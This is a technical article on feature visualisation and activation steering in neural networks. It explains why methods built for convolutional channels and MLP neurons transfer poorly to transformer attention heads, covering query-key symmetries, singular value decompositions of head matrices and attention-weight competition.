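# Feature visualisation and steering in the attention layers of transformers

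## Feature visualisation, steering and the attention layer

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for finding out what a part of a neural network responds to. Researchers find or synthesise inputs that activate that part most strongly, then inspect them. In steering, researchers change a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights, and observe the effect on the output. Both methods matured on parts of networks whose activity is a single number. These were first the channels of convolutional image networks and later the neurons and feature directions of transformers, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models. Transformers also contain attention layers, which move information from one position of the input to another, and it is much less obvious how to apply either method to them.

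### Finding the input that excites a unit

A convolutional network processes an image in layers, each made up of channels. A channel is a small filter, a grid of learned weights that slides over the layer below and computes the same weighted sum at every position, usually followed by a simple nonlinearity. This produces a map with one number per position, high where the patch underneath matches the filter and low elsewhere. Filters in the first layer act directly on pixels, so they can be displayed as small images, and many turn out to be edge detectors. Deeper filters act on the outputs of other channels, so their raw weights are hard to interpret by eye.

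Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, described two ways round this. The simpler is to run a dataset through the network and keep the inputs on which a unit is most active, its top dataset examples. They saw the trouble with it at once: nobody can say how many examples to keep or how to combine them, and often only some part of each input did the exciting. So they dropped the restriction to real inputs and posed an optimisation problem instead:

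x* = argmax h(x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation on input x, and ρ is the input's fixed size, which prevents the activation from being raised just by increasing the contrast. They started from random pixels, computed the gradient of the activation with respect to each pixel, moved the image a small step along that gradient, rescaled it, and repeated until the activation stopped rising. This method, called activation maximisation, follows gradients as training does, but it changes the input and keeps the weights fixed.

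The networks in that paper were deep belief nets and stacked denoising autoencoders, both now obsolete, trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. Most of the nine random starts that Erhan and colleagues tried ended in roughly the same pattern, although a deep unit's activation has many local maxima and different starts might well have led to different ones. Each pattern mostly excited its own unit and few others.

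Later work keeps the scheme and replaces the fixed norm with a penalty. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, give the general form:

x* = argmax [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

The function f is the number to be maximised, R penalises unnatural images, and λ sets the balance between them. The resulting image depends heavily on the choice of f. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which made the method popular, used GoogLeNet, a convolutional image classifier. In that network, f could be the activity of one channel at one place (a "neuron" in the article's usage), one channel over the whole image, the squared activity of an entire layer, or the output for a class such as "bee". The class output could be either the raw score, called the logit, or the probability produced by the softmax,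 a function that converts scores into shares that sum to one. Maximising the logit gave better pictures. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise a probability is to suppress the other classes, though Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert allow that the softmax may simply be hard to optimise through.

### Noise, and how to keep it out

Without a penalty, the method typically produces an image full of fine speckle that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. Natural images have most of their energy in low frequencies, meaning broad areas that change slowly from pixel to pixel. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, point out that the gradient, by contrast, often has large high-frequency components, and that networks are sensitive to these small, rapid variations. The same sensitivity makes adversarial examples possible,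 which are images altered imperceptibly so that a classifier gets them wrong. The architecture seems to be part of the cause. Strided convolutions and pooling shrink a map by skipping or merging positions, and Olah and colleagues show that each such operation creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient as it passes back to the pixels. They say they do not fully understand the effect.

The most direct remedy is to smooth the image, either by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels (a total variation penalty) or by blurring it slightly at every step, which amounts to a penalty that grows with frequency. Both methods weaken real edges as well as noise.

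Jitter takes a different route. Before each step the procedure shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount τ, so that what rises is the average activation over many such changes:

x* = argmax E_τ[ f(τ(x)) ]

After a small shift, a curve or an eye still has its effect, but a speckle pattern that works only in exact alignment with the pixel grid loses its effect, so the optimisation steps no longer reinforce it.

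Fourier parameterisation changes what the optimiser adjusts. Instead of pixel values it stores the image as a sum of waves, with coefficients z, and boosts the low frequencies by a factor w before converting back to pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

Gradient ascent then runs on z. Any image remains reachable and the peaks stay where they were, but the direction of steepest ascent changes, so broad shapes develop more readily than speckle. Olah and colleagues could not tell for sure whether this only speeds up the climb or also changes which peak it reaches. Their full recipe used 2,560 steps in a colour-decorrelated Fourier space, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, scale changes of up to 5 per cent, rotations of up to 5 degrees, and then a second, smaller shift. The choice of parameterisation affects the result. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) compared three parameterisations on the same network, and the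 plain pixel version still drifted towards adversarial noise.

One can go further and search only among images that a generative model produces. The results look like photographs, but nobody can tell which parts come from the unit and which from the generator. Every regulariser causes a milder form of this problem, because each one encodes an assumption about what images should look like.

The 2017 recipe also stopped working as networks grew. Fel and colleagues report that it needed about a dozen transformations on VGG, an older convolutional network, and that no number of transformations is enough on modern architectures, because high frequencies still get through. Their replacement, MACO, splits each Fourier coefficient into a magnitude (how strong a wave is) and a phase (where its crests fall). It fixes all the magnitudes at their average over natural images and optimises only the phases,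 on the grounds that human object recognition depends mostly on phase. MACO drops the penalty term and keeps only two of the random transformations, cropping and added noise.

### Real examples, and units that mix things up

Olah and colleagues argue that synthesising inputs is useful, even though real inputs are free of noise, because it separates what makes a unit fire from what merely accompanies it. For example, the photographs that most activate a fur detector will be full of dogs, and so of eyes, noses and lawns as well, and we cannot tell from the photographs alone which of these matters. Gradient ascent, by contrast, adds only what raises the unit's activation.

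Optimisation can mislead too. For one GoogLeNet unit, plain optimisation produced something like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. Olah and colleagues then synthesised several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them, and some of these images had no eyes. The unit turned out to respond mainly to fur texture. The dataset examples that activated it most strongly supported this reading, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Each method can be used to check the other, because real examples show the range of inputs that excite a unit and synthetic ones help to isolate the cause.

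Some units have no single interpretation. Another unit in the same network responded to cat faces, fox faces, and car bodies. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and its existence suggests that the individual neuron may be the wrong thing to look at. An alternative is to treat the activations of a whole layer as the coordinates of one point and look for meaningful directions in that space. A feature, in this sense, is a direction in activation space that stands for one recognisable property of the input. Activation maximisation works the same way for features, since f(x) can also measure how far the activity lies along a direction.

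### The transformer's residual stream

Most work on features now concerns transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are pieces of text in a language model and small patches in an image model, and turns each into a vector. The vectors then pass through alternating attention and feed-forward layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms of the residual stream, the vector at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Its individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give a model that behaves identically.

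A feed-forward layer (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. Each neuron projects the residual stream onto one direction, applies a nonlinearity, and writes back along a fixed direction, scaled by its activation. A neuron resembles a convolutional channel in that it uses the same weights at every token and produces one number per token. This is a large part of why the older methods carry over so easily to MLP neurons.

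To find features where no neuron lines up with them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a dictionary that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions:

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = c + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

The first line gives the activation of feature i, which is again one number per token. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and e_i and b_i are learned. The second line rebuilds the vector from the feature directions d_i and a constant c. Training minimises the squared error of x̂ plus a penalty on the total feature activation, which keeps most features at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to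 the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in text in several languages. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so the features may miss a good part of what the model represents at that point.

### Steering

Top examples and synthetic images are evidence about what drives a unit. They leave open whether the unit drives anything in its turn. A feature might be active on every line of faulty code while no later layer makes any use of it, in which case its activity would correlate with the model's behaviour and explain none of it. To find out, one has to intervene, and that is what steering does: it sets the unit to a chosen value (clamping), multiplies its activity, or adds a vector to the residual stream,

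h′ = h + αv

where h is the state at one layer and token, v is the direction, and α is the strength.

Templeton and colleagues studied both what activates one feature and how it affects the model's output. The feature fired on misspelt variable names in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid arguments, but not on a typo in ordinary English. They note that this shows only that the feature responds to bugs. They then gave the model a correct Python function and clamped the feature to three times its maximum activation, and the model continued the session with an invented error message. When the code did contain a bug and they clamped the feature to a large negative value, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug.

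The strength of this test is that the feature was interpreted from texts in which it was active, while the intervention was made in texts in which it was not. The main reservation is that the intervention can be stronger than anything ordinary text produces. When the Golden Gate Bridge feature was clamped at ten times its maximum activation, for example, the model described itself as the bridge. Such an experiment shows what a direction can cause, but is weaker evidence of what it does at its usual strength.

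Steering does not require a known feature. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) record the residual stream at one layer for two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one from the other. They multiply the difference by a coefficient to get the steering vector. Adding this vector while the model processed "I hate you because" produced the continuation "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In the language model GPT-2-XL, a wedding vector added at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words from roughly 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. A vector's effect depends on the state it is added to and on what the remaining layers compute from the result, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, so a vector that works on one set of prompts may not work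 on another.

### What an attention head computes

Everything so far works within one place or one token. Attention layers carry information between tokens, and each layer consists of several attention heads running in parallel. Textbooks usually describe the layer as stacking the heads' results and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results, so we can study each head separately. If x_i is the residual stream at token i, and we ignore the normalisation before the layer, a head does the following.

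1. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i. The query stands for what the token seeks, the key for what it offers for matching, and the value for what it can pass on. These vectors are short, often 64 or 128 numbers, where the residual stream of a large model can have more than ten thousand.
2. For the current token i and each token j that it may read from, it takes the dot product s_ij = q_i · k_j. This is the attention score. (Most implementations also divide it by the square root of the query's length.) In a language model, j runs over token i itself and the tokens before it.
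3. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im), which are positive and add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. The head averages the values with these weights: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
5. It multiplies the average by its output matrix, o_i = W_O r_i, and adds o_i to the residual stream at token i.

Substituting the first step into the others makes the structure plainer:

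s_ij = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

o_i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The queries, keys and values no longer appear, which leaves two matrix products. W_Qᵀ W_K, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. W_O W_V, the OV circuit, determines what the head writes once it attends. We can study the two separately because, if we run a model made only of attention layers, record all its attention weights, and run it again with those weights held fixed, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

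Elhage and colleagues found an error in one-layer models that shows the separate roles of the QK and OV circuits. A head may learn to raise the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit makes an attended "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay" as the next word. But attending to "keep" has the same effect whichever token attends to it. The head therefore also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and no setting of the two circuits can raise the first pair without also raising the second.

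The circuits also act on more directions than the units studied with the older methods. An MLP neuron reads along one direction and writes along one, whereas a head's QK and OV matrices can each have a rank (the number of independent directions on which a matrix acts) as high as the head dimension, which is often 64 or 128. At every token, the head produces a list of scores, a list of weights and an output vector, but no single activation. Activation maximisation and clamping both require a number to raise or set, and it is unclear which number in an attention head should play the part of the channel's activation.

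## What an attention head offers to maximise

An attention head computes many numbers between its input and its output, and researchers could try to maximise any of them. In order of computation, these are one coordinate (a channel) of a query, key or value vector; the attention score of a pair of tokens; the attention weight; the head's output along a chosen direction; and the size of that output. Each has a gradient, so activation maximisation can run on all of them, but what the resulting input would reveal about the head is a separate question. Researchers can answer much of it with fairly simple algebra before synthesising a picture.

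### Query, key and value channels

In form, a query channel looks just like a convolutional channel, since it computes the same weighted sum at every token. But the model makes no use of a single query coordinate. Queries and keys affect the rest of the computation only through their dot products, and many different sets of coordinates give the same dot products. Let A be any invertible matrix of the head's dimension, and replace the two weight matrices as follows:

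W_Q → A W_Q

W_K → A⁻ᵀ W_K

Here A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The new score is

(A q_i)ᵀ (A⁻ᵀ k_j) = q_iᵀ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ k_j = q_iᵀ k_j

which is the old score, for every pair of tokens. Biases do not get in the way, since, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows, transforming them along with the weights preserves the scores too.

Suppose a head has two dimensions, one token's query is (3, 1) and another token's key is (1, 2), so the score is 5. If A adds the second query coordinate to the first, the query becomes (4, 1), the key becomes (1, 1), and the score is still 5. Query channel 1 now measures the sum of the original channels 1 and 2, so activation maximisation would produce a different picture for it, even though the two models give identical outputs on every input. With a suitable A, any direction in the head's query space can become channel 1, so a picture of one channel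 is a picture of an arbitrary axis.

An MLP neuron avoids this problem because a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so if we mixed the inputs of two neurons, we couldn't unmix them afterwards. The main remaining freedom is the neuron's scale. For instance, *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that in the gated feed-forward layers of Llama-style models, one can multiply some of a neuron's input weights by a factor and divide its output weights by the same factor. This changes the size of the neuron's activation, but not which input activates it most.

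The value channels have the same problem as the queries and keys. Replace W_V by B W_V and W_O by W_O B⁻¹, for any invertible B. The attention weights are plain numbers, so B passes straight through the average and cancels:

W_O B⁻¹ Σ_j A_ij B v_j = W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j

(A_ij is the attention weight, not an entry of the matrix A above.) *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this freedom to rotate the values of language models and find axes that suit quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. Engineers can thus replace the value axes of a working model without changing its output.

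The key axes also matter for saving memory when a language model processes long texts. KeyDiff does this by discarding keys that point in nearly the same direction as other keys in the head. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that such a rule can discard different tokens in two models that have different weights but compute the same function. They do not dispute that the rule works well in practice, but they object to explaining its success by angles and lengths that the model's function does not determine. They propose measuring the difference between two keys by the squared change in score when one replaces the other, averaged over the queries that actually occur. This measure is the same in all the equivalent models.

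#### What rotary encoding changes

Most current language models encode position in a way that removes much of this freedom. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score then depends on the distance τ between the two tokens:

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R(τ) W_K x_j

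R(τ) is the combined rotation. Replacement weights must now preserve the score at every distance, and Yao and colleagues derive the conditions for this. At τ = 0 the condition is the same as before, so W_K must still change by A⁻ᵀ. For all other distances, A⁻ᵀ must also commute with R(τ), meaning that the order in which we apply them doesn't matter. When the pairs all rotate at different rates, the only matrices with this property rotate and rescale each pair separately.

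A head of dimension 128 thus has 128 free numbers in its queries and keys instead of 128², or 16,384. Many models also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. The heads in a group therefore cannot change their axes independently. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) shows that the two restrictions combine. By its formulas, a layer of 32 such heads in 8 groups has 1,024 free numbers, compared with 524,288 without either restriction.

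Under rotary encoding, a single query or key channel is still arbitrary, because a rotation within its pair mixes it with the other channel, but the pair as a whole no longer is. Rotation leaves the pair's length unchanged, and rescaling multiplies it by the same factor on every input, so the same input maximises the length of a given query pair in all equivalent models. The pair is therefore a more defensible target than the channel, though it may not correspond to anything recognisable. Rotary encoding does not act on the values, so it does not make them any less arbitrary.

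#### Could training favour the axes anyway?

The algebra concerns what a model's function determines, but training produces one particular set of matrices and might favour some axes over others. Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, discourages lopsided rescalings of queries against keys, but rotating both together does not change the penalty. Adam, the usual optimiser, adapts its step for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model's geometry is a fact about that model. They ask only that researchers show it is stable across random seeds and training runs before attributing it to anything more general.

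A query channel could have a clear, recurring meaning, but we would have to discover that empirically, whereas there is a structural reason to expect the axis of a convolutional channel or an MLP neuron to matter. The images that researchers have synthesised from keys, queries and values in vision transformers are noisy. Arbitrary axes would produce such noise, but noise has other causes too.

### The score of a token pair

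Any quantity that depends on queries and keys only through the scores does not change with the change of axes, and the obvious one to maximise is the score itself. If we ignore rotary encoding for now, the score is x_iᵀ M x_j, where M = W_QᵀW_K. It is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each token's vector when the other is fixed. Doubling both vectors quadruples the score, so a maximum exists only if we fix their lengths, as the normalisation before the layer roughly does.

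To find that maximum, we can use the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts:

M = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

s_ij = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j)

The u_k are perpendicular unit vectors on the query side, the v_k are perpendicular unit vectors on the key side, and the singular values σ_k are non-negative and in descending order. In a head of dimension 64, at most 64 of the singular values are non-zero. Each term contributes when the current token lies partly along u_k and the other token partly along v_k. One can think of the head as adding up the results of up to 64 separate matching rules.

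Over unit vectors, the score reaches its maximum, σ₁, when x_i = u₁ and x_j = v₁, even if σ₂ is almost as large. If σ₁ is 3 and σ₂ is 2.9, an even mixture of the first two pairs scores 2.95. The optimiser scores higher by dropping the second pair, so its result omits a rule nearly as strong as the first.

For convolutional units, researchers respond to this sort of one-sidedness by restarting from different random inputs, but that would not help here. The second pair is not a local maximum, because moving both tokens slightly towards the first pair always raises the score, and the same holds for every later pair. The only other peak is the first pair with both vectors reversed (−u₁ and −v₁), which gives the same score because the minus signs cancel. This analysis is idealised, as real inputs cannot produce every possible residual vector, and a search over pixels or words may well stall elsewhere.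 But where it stalls would then depend on the search, and we cannot count on it to find the head's other rules.

#### Does the top pair matter?

In at least one text model, trained heads rely on far more than their first pair, so a single picture may not suffice. To measure how many pairs heads need, Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, scored each pair by its singular value multiplied by how much real tokens vary along its two directions, then deleted the pairs with the lowest scores. In the last four layers of RoBERTa, which they tested on question answering, heads kept on average between 49 and 29 of their 64 pairs, depending on the threshold. Even at 29, the model's F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answers, fell only from 83.01 to 82.85. The method had picked out these layers as the most redundant, so 29 is closer to the low end of what heads use than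 to a typical figure.

Sanyal and colleagues also explain why a pair with a large singular value can be useless. If all tokens have about the same component along v_k, the k-th term adds about the same amount to every score for a given query, and adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the softmax output. In one comparison on the middle layers of RoBERTa, keeping pairs by singular value alone gave an F1 of 20.73, while their own ranking gave 59.77 with about ten fewer pairs per head. Maximising the score over unit vectors also favours the pairs with the largest singular values, so it would have the same problem.

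Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, looked at individual pairs of tokens. They used a task in which a language model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and examined heads that earlier work had linked to this task. For each attended token, they subtracted the average score of competing tokens from its score, then counted how many singular pairs they needed to account for the difference. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, they typically needed between one and four. The largest contributions often came from pairs with some of the smallest singular values. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the difference was no longer concentrated in a few pairs, so the particular directions seem to matter.

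This is more encouraging for singular pairs than for maximisation. A head's list of pairs may be a fair list of its matching rules, with only a few in use at a time. Franco and colleagues give a theoretical reason in a toy model, where a head trained to respond to particular pairs of features ends up with singular vectors pointing along them, one pair after another, up to the head's dimension. In real models they could not observe the features directly, and some heads needed many more terms than others. But if we want the list, a standard matrix routine computes all of it at once, while gradient ascent finds only the first pair, which the head may hardly use on the text in question.

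Looking only at the top pairs may miss less in image models. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that a few leading pairs held most of the energy of query-key interactions in a vision transformer trained on labelled images. Energy is not the same measure as contribution to a particular attention decision, so the results need not conflict. They suggest that the loss from looking only at the top pairs will vary from model to model.

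In larger language models, too, several rules can act on the same pair of tokens. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text about an "Aunt Mary Sue" that broke off after a second "Aunt Mary". Features for "Mary" on the query side matched features for "the token after Mary" on the key side. Independently, features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched on both sides. The cross terms between these two pairings were weak. A matrix needs a rank of at least two to produce this pattern, and Kamath and colleagues regard even a rank-two description as a drastic simplification.

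With rotary encoding, M becomes a family of matrices, one for each distance between the tokens. Sanyal and colleagues show that the rank cannot exceed the head dimension at any distance, but the best pair of vectors can change with the distance, by an amount that depends on the head. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) splits the score into a part that is the same at all distances and a part that varies. It defines ρ, which can be computed from the weights alone, as the squared size of the varying part relative to the constant part, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The heads with low ρ include the strongest induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Across four language models, the rank correlation between ρ and a head's induction behaviour ran from −0.55 to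 −0.74. Maximising the score at one distance may be enough for a head with low ρ. If ρ is high, the distance has to be chosen first, and the answer applies only to that distance.

### The attention weight

A token can have a high score and still receive little attention. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and Elhage and colleagues warn that scores for different query tokens are not comparable. A token with a score of 8 whose two rivals each score 9 receives a weight of 0.155, while a token with a score of 2 can receive nearly all the weight if its rivals score much lower. The weight is therefore a natural alternative to maximise, since it at least measures how much the head attends to the token.

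Take a query token that can attend to three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The weight of the first is

a = e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.665

Now leave the first token exactly as it is and change the other two until their scores are both −2. The first token's weight rises to

a = e² / (e² + e⁻² + e⁻²) = 0.965

Here the optimiser has only found competing tokens that match badly, so the result doesn't show what the head matches in the first token. To get the same weight by improving the first token, with the competing tokens' scores at 1 and 0, the optimiser would have to raise the first token's score from 2 to 4.62.

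The gradients show how strong the temptation is. Write s₁ for the score of the chosen token, s_j for that of a rival, and a_j for the rival's weight. Then

∂a/∂s₁ = a(1 − a)

∂a/∂s_j = −a · a_j

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the gradient of the first attention weight is 0.223 with respect to its own score, and −0.163 and −0.060 with respect to the other two. These gradients always sum to zero, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. A vision transformer that cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 16 by 16 patches has 196 patches, so an optimiser maximising the attention paid to one patch can also change the other 195 to lower their scores.

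The gradient, a(1 − a), also makes the search slow at both ends. As the weight a rises from 0.665 to 0.965, the gradient falls from 0.223 to 0.034, so improving the match further barely raises the weight. A patch that starts with an equal share of attention among 196 patches has a weight of 0.005 and a gradient of about 0.005, against a maximum of 0.25 when the weight is one half. Maximising the logarithm of the weight fixes the slow start, because its gradient is 1 − a, but this gradient still shrinks as the weight nears 1, and the search can still make the rival patches match worse as easily as before.

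Maximising a classifier's output probabilities raises a similar difficulty, and the solution there was to maximise the logit instead. The analogous step for attention is to maximise the score, but this ignores competition between tokens altogether. Franco and colleagues use an intermediate quantity, the difference between a token's score and the average score of the competing tokens. It has a steady gradient and takes the competing tokens into account, but the optimiser can also raise it by lowering their scores. In the example, the difference rises from 1.5 to 4 with no change to the first token.

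One can also hold the query token and the other tokens competing for attention fixed, and change only the attended token. The attention weight then rises whenever the score does, so the same input maximises both. In the deeper layers of a vision transformer, it is hard to change only one token by editing pixels, because earlier attention layers have already mixed information between patches.

Competition between keys may be part of what a head computes, so we cannot simply remove it. A head could implement a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A's keys higher scores than B's. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *HeadVis*, a study of attention heads at Anthropic, and say that their analysis could not detect it because it considers one pair of tokens at a time. Kamath and colleagues report the same limit for their method of explaining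 scores. If heads use such rules, an input synthesised to maximise a single score would not show them, and one synthesised to maximise the attention weight would not separate them from the effect of lowering competing keys' scores.

### The head's output

What the head adds to the residual stream reflects both the attention and the content that it moves, and no change of axes inside the head affects it. To get a single number from it, we can choose a direction d in the residual stream and measure how far the output lies along it:

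d · o_i = Σ_j A_ij (dᵀ W_O W_V x_j)

Each token contributes its attention weight multiplied by a linear reading of its content. The sum of these contributions is the closest thing in the head to an MLP neuron's activation. However, it can rise either because the attended tokens contain more of what the head writes along d or because the head attends more to tokens that already contain it. If only the first token contributes in the three-token example, lowering the other tokens' attention scores raises the output by 45 per cent with no change in content. Later layers receive only the total, so a small contribution from each of many tokens can have the same effect as a large one from a single token.

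Choosing d is difficult. A singular value decomposition of the OV matrix, W_O W_V, gives candidate pairs, each with one direction that the head reads and one that it writes. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses these pairs to interpret heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) combines this decomposition with that of the QK matrix and treats a head as a set of channels. Information passes from one token to another when the two match on a singular pair of the QK matrix and the attended token also contains something that a singular direction of the OV matrix reads. On this view, even a single channel needs four directions, for the query, key, content and output, whereas a neuron needs only two.

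Maximising the size of the output, ‖o_i‖, avoids the choice of d but has the same problem as maximising scores. When all the attention goes to one token of fixed length, the output is largest if that token lies along the leading read direction of W_O W_V, so maximisation again finds only that direction. When attention is spread out, contributions from different tokens can cancel, so a head that moves a lot of information may have a small output. Size is more useful for sorting real examples than for synthesising new ones. Luger and colleagues collect the token pairs for which a head's output is largest, and such a collection can contain several kinds of behaviour.

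#### One direction or many

An MLP neuron writes along one fixed direction, so a neuron that fires equally for cats and cars adds the same vector in both cases, and later layers can tell the two apart only by using other neurons. This is superposition, in which a model spreads each feature over several units and each unit takes part in several features. An attention head, by contrast, can write in as many independent directions as it has dimensions. It can write one vector when it attends to a cat and a very different one when it attends to a car, so a later layer can distinguish them from that head's output alone.

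Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, which is impossible for a neuron. Their example is a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that links the two halves of a year, links the pieces of a long word, and links a line break to the previous one. The head's outputs for these three behaviours form separate clusters, although they do not establish whether other heads contribute to the behaviours. Maximising the size of this head's output would at best show whichever behaviour produces the largest output.

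A head can also write along many directions while doing only one thing. A head that copies the attended token has to write a different vector for each token. By a rough measure based on eigenvalues, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer language model did a good deal of copying. If we chose d as the direction that raises the probability of "Ralph", activation maximisation would return an input containing "Ralph", and the same would happen for each of the some 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Each result would be correct, but none would show that the head copies tokens in general. Researchers have tried to replace heads with smaller units that write along one direction each, but a behaviour like copying is then split across many units.

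#### Content from elsewhere

All these targets involve the residual vector x_j at the attended token, and above the first layer that vector contains more than the token itself. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an earlier "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at its position. The later head's keys responded to those features rather than to the word "a" itself. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08.

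At each position, a convolutional channel can be affected only by a fixed region of the image, its receptive field, so a researcher can crop a top example to that region and be sure that it contains the cause. For a head in a middle layer, the content at one token may come from anywhere in an image, or from anywhere earlier in a text. An optimiser can therefore raise a score through words or patches other than the query token and the attended one.

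The table compares the candidates with a convolutional channel.

| Target | What fixes its axis | What maximising it tends to return | Main shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional channel | The nonlinearity acting on that channel | A pattern within a known region that excites one filter | The channel may be polysemantic |
| Query, key or value channel | Nothing in the model's function; rotary encoding fixes only pairs of query and key coordinates | A pattern for an arbitrary axis | An equivalent model gives a different picture |
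| Score of a token pair | The matrix W_QᵀW_K | The top singular pair | Misses the head's other matching rules and all competition |
| Attention weight | The scores of all the tokens together | A better match, worse rivals, or both | Can rise with the chosen token unchanged; gradient fades near 0 and 1 |
| Output along a direction | The researcher's choice of direction | Content that the head writes along it, or more attention to such content | Shows one of many directions |
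| Size of the output | The matrix W_O W_V, together with the attention weights | The content that the head writes most strongly | Hides weaker behaviours; contributions can cancel |

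## Images that drive attention layers in vision transformers

The simplest way to apply feature visualisation to attention is to treat each channel of a query, key or value like a convolutional channel and synthesise an image for it. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) tried this in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* and got mostly noise. The same procedure gave readable images for the feed-forward layers, so the problem seems to be the choice of target rather than vision transformers themselves.

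### Queries, keys and values

A vision transformer holds a list of numbers for each patch p at each layer l. Ghiasi and colleagues picked one position i in the list and added up its value over all the patches:

L(x) = Σ_p A_l,p,i(x)

This is the same as maximising one convolutional channel over a whole image. They started from random noise and solved

x* = argmax Σ_k [ L(a_k(x)) − λ TV(a_k(x)) ]

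TV is the total variation penalty, λ is 0.00005, and each a_k is a random alteration of the image. The paper prints the TV term with a plus sign but describes it as a penalty. Each of the 400 steps used eight altered copies of the image. The alterations were a shift of up to 32 pixels in each direction, a random rescaling and offset of the colours, and Gaussian noise that faded to zero by the end of the run. Each image took at most 90 seconds on a single graphics card.

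Most of the work used ViT-B/16, an image classifier with 12 blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The model represents a patch by 768 numbers everywhere except inside the feed-forward layer, where it uses 3,072. A 768-number key consists of the keys of 12 heads, 64 numbers each, joined end to end.

High-frequency patterns dominated the images for queries, keys and values, and Ghiasi and colleagues could not tell early layers from deep ones by looking at them. (Elsewhere in the paper they say the problem is more extreme in deeper layers, which is not quite consistent with this.) The images for the inner feed-forward layer, taken after its nonlinearity, were much better, showing edges and textures in early layers, and parts of objects and then whole objects in later ones. One image from layer 5 looked like gravel. The real photograph that most activated the same feature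 showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the feature was active on the pebbles but not on the lizard.

Ghiasi and colleagues judged readability by eye. They paired each synthetic image with the ImageNet photographs that most activated the feature and a map of where in each photograph it was active. They report no ratings by outside viewers and no count of the channels that failed. Sometimes the photographs led to a more accurate interpretation than the synthetic image alone. For one CLIP feature, the synthetic image showed a crowd of people, but the top photographs suggested that the feature responds to many copies of any object.

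The paper also covers 38 models, including the DeiT, CoaT, ConViT, PiT, Swin and Twin families, which is evidence that the method works on feed-forward features in many architectures. Ghiasi and colleagues do not report trying queries, keys and values on every model, so the results do not show that these fail in all of them.

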